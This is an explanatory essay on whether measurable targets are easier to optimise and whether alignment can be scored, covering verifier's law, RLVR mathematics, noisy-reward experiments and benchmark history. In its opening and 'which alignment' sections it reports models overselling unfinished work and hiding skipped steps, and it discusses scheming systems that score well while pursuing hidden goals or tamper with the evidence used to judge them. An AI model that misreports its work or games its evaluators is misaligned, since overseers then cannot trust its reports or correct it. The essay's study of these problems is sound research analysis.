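# Are measurable targets easier to optimise than fuzzy ones, and can alignment be made measurable?

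## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Suppose a company wants its language model to write better programs. It can give the model thousands of programming problems, run each program against a set of tests and count the passes. The count takes seconds and costs almost nothing, and an automatic procedure can use it to adjust the model. Suppose the company also wants the model to be honest about work that nobody will check, for example by reporting that it skipped a step or guessed a number. The company has no such count for honesty. Someone would have to go through the work to find out whether the model's report was honest, which is expensive, and the model may behave differently when there are signs that the work will be inspected.

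Many researchers think AI improves fastest on whatever people can score. They say that most scores measure capability (what a system can do when it tries), and that alignment falls behind because it mostly has no score. Alignment here means whether a system tries to do what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Others reply that researchers can build scores for alignment that are good enough to optimise.

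In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) complained about the honesty of current models after months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He wrote that they oversold unfinished work and failed to mention problems, mostly on large tasks or tasks that a program cannot easily check. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. If he then asked whether it had completed the instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. His impression was that models were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work.

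This is one heavy user's experience, on long autonomous tasks unlike most people's use. Greenblatt also gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about them. That is roughly the claim at issue, stated as a forecast.

### Targets, proxies and loops

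The *target* is what people want from a system, such as working programs or honest reports, whether or not anyone can score it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the target, such as the share of tests passed. A *verifier* is any procedure that scores an output, such as a test suite, an answer key, a human rater or another model. An *optimisation loop* is a cycle of trying something, scoring it and keeping what scored better.

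AI development uses two such loops. In the training loop, the model produces many answers, the verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats many times without human intervention. In the research loop, a team of researchers tries a new training method, measures the resulting model on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), and keeps the method if the score improves. Other teams then copy what worked.

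The training loop and the research loop need different things from a verifier. Training needs an enormous number of scores, so a verifier that takes an hour of an expert's time per answer is close to useless there. The same verifier may serve the research loop well, since a team only needs enough scored answers to tell one method from another. For example, no company can pay experts to redo a million tasks to measure honesty about unchecked work, but it could pay them to redo two hundred and compare two models. Being unable to train on a property therefore doesn't mean that a team can't tell whether it is making progress on it, though people often draw that conclusion.

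### Three properties that "measurable" merges

When someone calls a target measurable, they may mean that experts agree on what success is, that checking for success takes few resources, or that the score is valid, meaning it reflects the target it stands for. A target can have some of these properties and lack others.

People can agree on what counts as success even when checking for it is slow and expensive. Oncologists, for example, agree that a cancer drug meant to prolong life succeeds if patients live longer, but finding out whether they do takes a large trial and several years.

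Greenblatt's attempts to automate his own checking show that a check can be easy to run but have little validity. He had a separate instance of the model review the work. The reviews were reasonable on simple cases, but in general the quality that a reviewer reported correlated surprisingly poorly with actual progress. This was partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better despite accomplishing less, so selecting the best-reviewed runs would sometimes have meant keeping the worst ones.

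A score can be valid without agreement among experts. Ten professionals may well disagree about which of two jokes is better, but for a comedian who wants a particular audience to laugh, the share of a thousand listeners who laugh is still a valid score for how funny that audience finds a joke.

These terms slightly change the usual contrast between passing programming tests and reporting honestly. People agree on whether a program passes its tests, and this is easy to check. The tests' validity is decent but incomplete, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an input they never tried. People would also mostly agree on whether a model's report was honest if they knew exactly what the model had done. Honesty is harder to measure because the good check takes a lot of work and the easier checks are poor. So "fuzzy" isn't quite the right word for this target, and more precise definitions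 of honesty would only help a little.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. An optimisation loop improves what its verifier scores, and does so faster when scores are cheap and reliable.
2. The targets of capability research mostly return such scores.
3. The targets of alignment research mostly do not.
4. So capability advances faster than alignment.

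Few people dispute the premise about loops in this mild form. A stronger form, called verifier's law, holds that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to the ease of verifying the task. But the mild form concerns only the proxy, and the target may not improve along with it. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people optimise for it, is a reason to doubt capability scores too.

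Comparing capability with alignment only works if "measurable" means the same thing for both. The comparison is inconsistent if it judges capability by how easy benchmarks are to run, but alignment by whether its scores are valid. Alignment scores are also easy to produce, since one model can grade another's answers for honesty. Capability benchmarks can also lack validity, since exam questions may be a weak guide to whether a model is useful in an office. A fair comparison would look at how much validity researchers can achieve on each side for a given amount of checking effort.

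There is reason to expect a difference even on those terms. If a company overestimates its coding model, customers' programs break and the company finds out. The equivalent for alignment would be observing whether a deployed system takes a seriously harmful action when it has the chance. Researchers cannot safely set up that situation, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper for the UK's AI Security Institute.

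The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the three numbered premises leave out. One is that alignment does not receive enough extra effort to make up for its worse scores. The other is that improving capability does not also improve alignment. A model that understands instructions better may also follow them more faithfully, so a loop that scores only capability could still improve some aspects of alignment.

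### Where the argument comes from

The best-known early version is "You get what you measure", Part I of the essay *What failure looks like* (2019) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for actions that lead to the vote. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. The helper has to understand why the advice would lead somewhere Bob wants to go. Christiano's other contrasts include reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life.

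Easy-to-measure goals have always been easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search over many possible actions, but doesn't similarly improve human reasoning about the future. The measurable proxies then diverge from what people wanted. For example, law enforcement that optimises for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice and repair the proxy. Eventually the system becomes too complex to repair by unaided human reasoning, so people have to make repairs by trial and error, which requires another easily measured objective. This step matters a lot to the argument because the obvious response to a bad proxy is to fix it.

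Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, was less worried about this step. He imagined a system that reduces recorded crime by making the report forms longer. People would quickly see what it was doing and patch it, and they would have to patch it many times before it found a trick they missed. He expected the remaining gap between proxy and target to be fairly small, at least for systems not much beyond those of the time. That seems right for crude tricks, but patching removes only the tricks people can see.

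*What failure looks like* is about society at large, and comparing alignment research with capability research applies its argument more narrowly. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) splits Part I of the essay into separate claims, including that easy-to-measure goals are easier to pursue today and that machine learning is *differentially* good at pursuing them. The second claim is the one that makes AI a special case, since the first could be true of any bureaucracy.

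An early critic, grue_slinky, disputed the special case in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), arguing that people with a new tool try it on everything and quickly notice where it fails to solve their problem. The critic's example was George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of optimisation problems, in the late 1940s and later used it to plan his own diet. The computer prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. When Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, it prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. The critic also saw no sign of Christiano's scenario as the 2010s ended, and asked why anyone should single out ease of measurement when deep learning had other weaknesses, such as its need for massive datasets and its poor grasp of causes.

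Readers gave two fairly convincing replies. Dantzig could read the menu before he ate anything, but a system that acts on its own gives people less chance to check first, and its mistakes may be less obvious than a menu with far too much vinegar. One reader expected deep learning to overcome the other weaknesses in time, and thought the one most likely to remain was the difficulty of doing what people mean rather than what they measure. The objection about missing evidence was stronger when the critic made it than it is now, and only evidence can answer it.

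Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, moved the discussion from goals to tasks in a 2024 post called "Crisp and fuzzy tasks". As Bowkis and colleagues restate his distinction, a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the outcome. Tasks lie on a spectrum between the two.

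Fuzziness alone need not stop an optimisation loop. Nobody can write down a complete rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people judge it easily. The serious cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong and not merely varied. A little notation shows why that matters. Say that judge $i$ gives an output the score

$$s_i = t + b + e_i$$

where $t$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error that all the judges share, and $e_i$ is that judge's own error, which is independent of the others' and zero on average. Averaging over many judges makes the individual errors cancel, and the result approaches $t + b$. More judges therefore cure disagreement, at a price. They do nothing about the shared error, and a loop that optimises the average will reward outputs that make $b$ larger just as readily as outputs that make $t$ larger.

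### The reply that good enough proxies exist

The main counterargument, which Leike himself makes, is that alignment does have usable scores. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) lists areas where he thinks researchers have already made progress measurable. When a weaker supervisor trains a strong model, researchers can measure performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong model that a training method closes. For models in production, they can use automated auditing, in which one model tries to draw another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. In other areas, he suggests researchers could write a rubric, optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat.

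Leike does not need these proxies to be perfect. He calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best alignment metric available. His goal is also more modest than aligning a superintelligence directly. The proxies have to stay valid long enough to produce an AI researcher that is about as good as a human one and that people can trust to carry the work further. Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, though it spent a good part of 2025 on them. One reader disputed the validity of PGR in a comment on the post, saying that anyone can compute it but that it does not reflect the hard thing researchers are trying to study.

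Leike and Greenblatt describe Claude Opus 4.5 differently. Leike reports that auditing found it more aligned than Sonnet 4.5, which was itself a lot more aligned than the models of the previous May. Greenblatt complained that it and one other model oversold their work. He attributed the contrast with Anthropic's published descriptions partly to his unusual use of the models and partly to the company overfitting to its own metrics. Leike and Greenblatt may also have been looking for different things. Leike's examples of audit scenarios include a shopping assistant for the dark web and an AI that faces shutdown unless it harms people, and a model could behave perfectly in both and still oversell its work.

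### Which alignment

"Alignment" refers to several aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three in the research literature, which differ both in what researchers want to align and in what they want to align it to. The last column of the table adds the main obstacle to scoring each aim.

| Aim | What researchers want to align | To what | Main obstacle to a score |
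|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that people can measure locally | The developer's intentions | Cost of checking long or difficult work |
| Social judiciousness | Deployed systems in realistic settings | An outside moral or social standard | Disagreement about the standard; slow, diffuse effects |
| Takeover avoidance | The goal that a very capable future system pursues | Goals that do not involve taking over | Good behaviour in a test may conceal the goal |

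The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on takeover, and spread to the everyday work of making models follow instructions. The argument about measurement depends heavily on which meaning is used. If alignment means task reliability, it overlaps heavily with capability, and the premise that it produces no scores is mostly false, because a developer can count factual errors or ignored instructions much as it counts failed tests. The premise is strongest when alignment means avoiding takeover. The worry there is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and a scheming system has a strong reason to score well.

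Progress on one aim can even be a setback for another. A model that invents fewer facts is more reliable and may reduce the spread of misinformation. But Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about AI takeover may object to this improvement, because it makes the system more competent without making its goals any safer. They ask researchers to distinguish the high-level ideal from the "alignment proxies" that experiments use.

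Honesty about unchecked work falls somewhere between reliability and takeover avoidance. A padded progress report is an ordinary failure of reliability, and a company that loses customers over it will probably find ways to score the more visible cases. Greenblatt does not think the current behaviour reflects a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. He worries that a far more capable system with the same drive to appear successful could tamper with the evidence people use to judge it, and that its developers would then learn very little from the scores for the visible cases.

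## How a training loop uses a score, and why noisy scores slow it down

Scores affect a model most directly in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training loop in which a program, called the verifier, compares answers with an answer key or runs code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. In a 2025 year-end review that Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described RLVR as the major new stage in training language models.

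### One update, step by step

The most popular algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, it goes through these four steps, as described in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026).

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \ldots, y_G$ to the same problem $x$.
2. The verifier checks each answer and returns a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
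3. The algorithm computes each answer's *advantage* $A_i$, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group average, in standard deviations.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

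where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\eta$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely.

Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times and two answers match the answer key. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update pushes the model strongly towards each correct answer and more weakly away from each wrong one. Every word in an answer gets the same push, so if a correct answer contains a harmless mistake, the update reinforces the mistake too.

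If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is common on hard problems, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts fails all eight in about 92% of groups. In Rad and colleagues' idealised analysis, learning with a perfect verifier is fastest when the model succeeds about half the time. By their formula, learning is about a fifth as fast at 10% success and less than a hundredth as fast at 1%. If the model never produces a correct answer, it never learns to, however good the verifier is. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it can already find, but can't reliably take it beyond them.

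### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei stated verifier's law, which holds that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to the task's verifiability. Wei also predicts, as part of the law, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions, each of which contributes something different to the training update.

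- Objective truth means that everyone agrees what a good solution is, which gives the reward a single meaning. If annotators disagree, the same answer can earn 1 from one of them and 0 from another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models this disagreement as noise in the reward, with a variance proportional to the disagreement.
- Fast checks take a few seconds each. Their speed limits how many updates fit into a week of training.
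- Checks at scale can run many at a time. A small experiment by Rad and colleagues, with 10,239 programming problems, eight answers to each and two passes through the data, needed about 164,000 checks.
- Low noise means that the score tracks the quality of the solution closely, so that positive advantages mostly go to better answers.
- Graded reward means that it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem. If eight programs all fail but one passes nine tests out of ten, a pass-or-fail check gives no update, while the share of tests passed gives a useful one.

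Wei explains the law by saying that a network learns most when it can take many gradient steps with a lot of signal in each. Fast, scalable checks make many steps possible, and the other three conditions provide the signal. He concedes that most benchmarks lack a graded reward, but says one can average pass-or-fail results over many examples. That average measures the model as a whole and can't rank eight failed answers to one problem, so it is more useful to researchers comparing models than to the training algorithm.

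Karpathy's version of the idea, in a November 2025 post that Willison also quotes, includes a requirement missing from Wei's list, which is that the environment must be resettable so the model can start a fresh attempt. GRPO depends on this because it compares several attempts from the same starting point. A model can make eight such attempts at a programming problem, but not at a negotiation with a particular customer.

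How verifiable a task is also depends on what someone has prepared in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths competition and a good set of tests for a program. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post, points out that checking a competition answer is trivial with the key, but almost as hard as solving the problem if there is no key. Developers need the key only during training, and they hope that what the model learned carries over to problems that have no key.

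### What random noise costs

A real verifier passes some wrong answers and fails some correct ones. Suppose it passes a correct answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and that nothing else about the answer affects the result. If a share $s$ of the model's answers are truly correct, the overall pass rate is

$$q = ts + f(1-s) = f + (t-f)s$$

When the true success rate rises by $\delta$, the pass rate rises by only $(t-f)\delta$. For example, with $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.5$, a true gain of 10 percentage points raises the pass rate by 2 points.

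The smaller gain is harder to distinguish from luck. A single pass-or-fail check has variance $q(1-q)$, so the pass rate over $n$ independent checks has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. If researchers want the visible gain to be at least $k$ standard errors, they need

$$n = \frac{k^2\,q(1-q)}{\big((t-f)\,\delta\big)^2}$$

If a model is truly right half the time, a perfect verifier gives $q = 0.5$ and $t - f = 1$, so $n = 0.25\,k^2/\delta^2$. The judge above gives $q = 0.6$ and $t - f = 0.2$, so $n = (0.24/0.04)\,k^2/\delta^2 = 6\,k^2/\delta^2$, which is 24 times as many checks. Detecting a 5-point gain over a known starting rate at two standard errors takes 400 checks with the perfect verifier and 9,600 with the judge.

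The 9,600 checks would cost $96 at a cent each, but $960,000 if each took $100 of an expert's time. By the same arithmetic, the company that pays experts to redo two hundred tasks for each of two models can detect a difference of about 10 points between the models if the experts are always right, but only a difference of about 49 points if they are as noisy as the judge in the example.

In training, the noise shrinks the expected gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers, which Rad and colleagues show is $(t-f)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. At 50% true success, the gap is 2 for a perfect verifier and about 0.41 for the noisy judge, so training moves in the right direction at about a fifth of the speed. Making each update as reliable as with a perfect verifier multiplies the number of checks by the square of the ratio between those gaps, which is the same factor of 24. The penalty is worse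 when correct answers are rare. At 10% true success, the noisy judge needs about 69 times as many checks as a perfect one, because the wrong answers it accepts outnumber the correct ones.

Some verifiers in use are much better than this. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If those errors were random, they would multiply the number of checks at 50% success by about 1.2 for the rule-based checker and 3.8 for the language model. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that multiple-choice questions have an error of this kind built in, because a model that reasons badly can still guess the right option. With four options, pure guessing makes $f$ equal to 0.25.

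Rad and colleagues tested how noise affects training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to write Python programs, and randomly flipped the test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $t - f$ | Wrong answers passed ($f$) | Correct answers failed ($1-t$) | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
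| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results fall in the order the formula predicts. The two runs with $t - f = 0.3$ differ because most answers were wrong at the start. When the verifier passed 70% of wrong answers, about five in six passing answers were wrong. When it passed no wrong answers but failed 70% of correct ones, the model had fewer passing answers to learn from, but all of them were correct. In the last row, a verifier slightly worse than chance almost completely destroyed the model's ability.

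Rad and colleagues describe their finding as "rate, not fate": as long as $t$ exceeds $f$, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. Their experiment is stronger evidence for the slowing than for the identical end point, because they stopped every run after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Gupta and Joshi report another study in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Flipping 40% of the rewards gives $t - f = 0.2$, as poor as the judge in the worked example. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

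There is also a theoretical exception when developers penalise the model for drifting too far from the starting model, as they often do. Training then settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty's. Noise weakens the reward's pull, so the model settles at a lower accuracy, and longer training alone may not close the gap.

Developers who know a verifier's error rates can partly compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, built two corrections into GRPO, and both improved training. One way to correct the signal is to divide it by $t - f$. This restores its average size but also magnifies its randomness, so training still needs the extra checks.

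Random noise slows optimisation but doesn't prevent it. This holds only while $t$ is larger than $f$ and the errors are random. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are a more serious problem, and more checks don't help with them.

### Other explanations for uneven progress

Verifier's law seems to fit the record well, since models improved fastest at mathematics and programming. But programming also has an enormous amount of public text to learn from and a large market, so we can't tell from its progress whether verifiability, training data or demand mattered most.

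Karpathy's own view has moved in this direction. In the November 2025 post he called verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI will automate. He also wrote, in text that MarketNews reproduces, that abilities nobody can verify have to come from generalisation or from weaker methods such as imitation. At an event in San Francisco in April 2026, which Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* describes, he added other factors. A summary of his talk, as MarketNews carries it, gives a rough formula:

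$$\text{capability spike} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

Karpathy had a language model write that summary and posted it after reading it through, so the multiplication signs shouldn't be taken too literally. Nobody has measured the four factors, and they aren't independent, since companies give more attention to tasks that earn money.

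His chess example is more informative than the formula. Chess has a nearly ideal verifier, because the rules determine who won. Yet according to notes on the talk titled *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, OpenAI's models got better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the company added chess data to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A defender of verifier's law could answer that specialised chess programs became superhuman by playing against themselves, with the game's result as the only reward. That supports the law as a claim about what training *could* achieve, but not as an explanation of which abilities a general model has, because those also depend on what its developers chose to train.

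Wei's evidence has a selection problem too. He observes that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has solved most of them so far. But he says a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore contain few hard-to-verify tasks, so a high success rate on these benchmarks can't show that AI improves more slowly on hard-to-verify tasks.

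### Models that improved under random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against the simple story. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried either no useful information about correctness or misleading information. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points when they rewarded the format of an answer, and by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched an incorrect label. The paper's later abstract reports a rise of 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards.

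A random reward has $t = f$, so by the formula above the model should learn nothing from it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word). The limit is proportional to the token's current probability. With a 20% limit, a token the model chooses half the time can gain 10 percentage points in one update, while a token it chooses 1% of the time can gain only 0.2 points. They argue that this amplifies habits the model already has, such as solving maths problems by writing code. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that code appeared in about 65% of the model's answers before training with spurious rewards and in over 90% afterwards, and that accuracy rose along with code use.

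Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate fell to zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and repeated the training. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly wrecked the model's ability. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the prompt format, which only restored the performance it already had with a different prompt.

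The results on the fresh arithmetic problems are the most convincing evidence here because they match the formula for $t - f$ equal to 1, 0 and −1. Rad and colleagues' experiment is also consistent with the formula. When half of all answers passed regardless of correctness, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points.

Contamination may still not be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama models and QwQ, and calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal by itself. The Llama results matter more here because QwQ comes from the same team as Qwen. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and others, who found that random rewards don't reliably help and attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and evaluations.

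*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separated the effect of the question from that of the instruction by replacing maths questions with random tokens and training a version of OLMo-2, an openly documented model, with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt kept the usual instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper's explanation is that the instruction can draw out useful behaviour the model already has, which some random updates then happen to reinforce.

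Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. For verifier's law, the mechanism matters less than the need for a control. On MATH-500, random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain that true rewards did, so a higher score after RLVR doesn't show that the verifier's information caused the gain. Researchers need to compare against random rewards, using problems newer than the model and more than one model family. The doubts about Qwen apply to much more than these experiments, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used at least one Qwen model.

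### Law, tendency or slogan

Taken literally, "proportional" is wrong. Wei gives no scale that combines his five conditions, so ease of training has no single quantity to be proportional to. Where one condition can be measured, the relation isn't linear, because halving $t - f$ roughly quadruples the checks needed to detect a gain. Even with the same perfect verifier, a model that succeeds on half its attempts learns over a hundred times faster than one that succeeds on 1%.

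Factoring a very large number into primes shows how much a model's starting point can matter. A computer can check a proposed answer with one multiplication, thousands of times a second and without error. But a near miss gives no hint of the right answer, and a model that guesses will practically never be correct, so training has nothing to reinforce. Wei could say that the task lacks a graded reward, or that it isn't "possible to solve" in the relevant sense, but the law predicts less if it relies heavily on that second condition.

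Measurable targets do tend to be easier to optimise. For a given model that sometimes succeeds, faster, cheaper and less noisy checks make training easier, and both the mathematics of the update and the experiments with added noise support this. But a target is not necessarily out of reach because its judges are unreliable. If a judge of honesty were right only somewhat more often than chance, and its mistakes were random, a company could work out how many extra judgements it needed and decide whether to pay for them.

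## How benchmarks direct a research field

The research loop can direct a field when many teams work on the same tasks and a public ranking shows them which method to copy. This works only if the teams trust the benchmark.

### The common task method

The US government adopted this way of working for speech recognition research in the 1980s, after a long gap in funding. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, led a committee that criticised machine translation research in 1966, and in 1969 he attacked speech recognition research too. He argued that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything clear from them. The US government funded no research in either field between 1975 and 1986.

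Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, got funding restarted in 1986 by making progress hard to fake. Under the common task method, every team receives the same training data and builds a system for the same task. A neutral referee, in this case the National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs each system on test data the teams have never seen and reports the scores.

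Researchers disliked this testing at first, but teams that had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and some groups joined without any funding. Error rates typically fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off at a point that depended on the task and the quality of the data. Most of the progress came from many small improvements, which people can find only if scoring is quick and easy. By the formula in the previous section, telling a 1-point gain from luck takes about 10,000 checks when a system is right half the time, and a computer can check that many transcribed words in seconds.

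A falling error rate also made it easy to ask sponsors for more money. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into machine learning's main way of evaluating models and coordinating research. Contest organisers now openly encourage copying. In *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), ARC Prize told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy a template or an existing submission and try to improve it. One prize-winning team built extra machinery around its model, but its best run had all of it switched off. The team could tell from the score which version worked best without having to understand why.

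The common task method can work even when a task has no single right answer. Two good translators rarely write the same sentence, yet machine translation improved greatly under this method, later with automatic scores that compared a system's output with human translations. But a good score doesn't guarantee a useful result. Netflix paid $1 million to the team that best predicted its customers' film choices, and never used the winning algorithm.

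### Why reusing the test did less damage than expected

Every score a referee reports reveals a little about the hidden test. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A team that knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scored below 50%, and then take a majority vote on each question. Each set is only slightly better than chance on this particular test, but the small advantages add up. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the expected score is about

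$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this example that comes to 79%, although the team would still get only 50% on new questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed limiting how much a leaderboard reveals about its hidden test data by reporting a new score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best. Teams can overfit to that data without meaning to cheat, because they keep whatever happens to score well. By 2024, the organisers of an earlier ARC contest had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

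In image recognition, where researchers have checked most carefully, the damage was small. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources, repeated the original labelling process and tested a decade's worth of models. They split the change in a model's error rate $L$ into three parts:

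$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling luck}}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the larger populations of images that they represent.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test, far more than random sampling could explain. Newer models tended to lose less, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, since their designers had more chances to tune them to the old test. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an old method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the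 drop to slightly harder images.

The order of the models barely changed, although the best CIFAR-10 model looks less robust if one counts errors, because its error rate nearly tripled while the old method's less than doubled. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence from the contest platform Kaggle, where public rankings predicted rankings on hidden data well, even in contests with thousands of teams.

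In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt concludes that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, while accuracy figures don't. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a noisy dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

Rankings are mostly enough for a research loop, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release also needs accurate absolute scores. A benchmark could correctly rank two models by honesty and still badly understate how often both mislead people.

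Hardt doesn't think the old stability extends to language models. Developers train them on much of the internet, so one model may have had more practice for a test than another. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two sets of maths questions, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed under ordinary testing but were much more similar after every model had practised on the task. Many language-model benchmarks also combine results from many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change which strong model comes first.

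### How fast recent benchmarks fell

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. On Tier 4, its hardest part, the best model scored about 5% at launch in July 2025. Epoch AI reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded to 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

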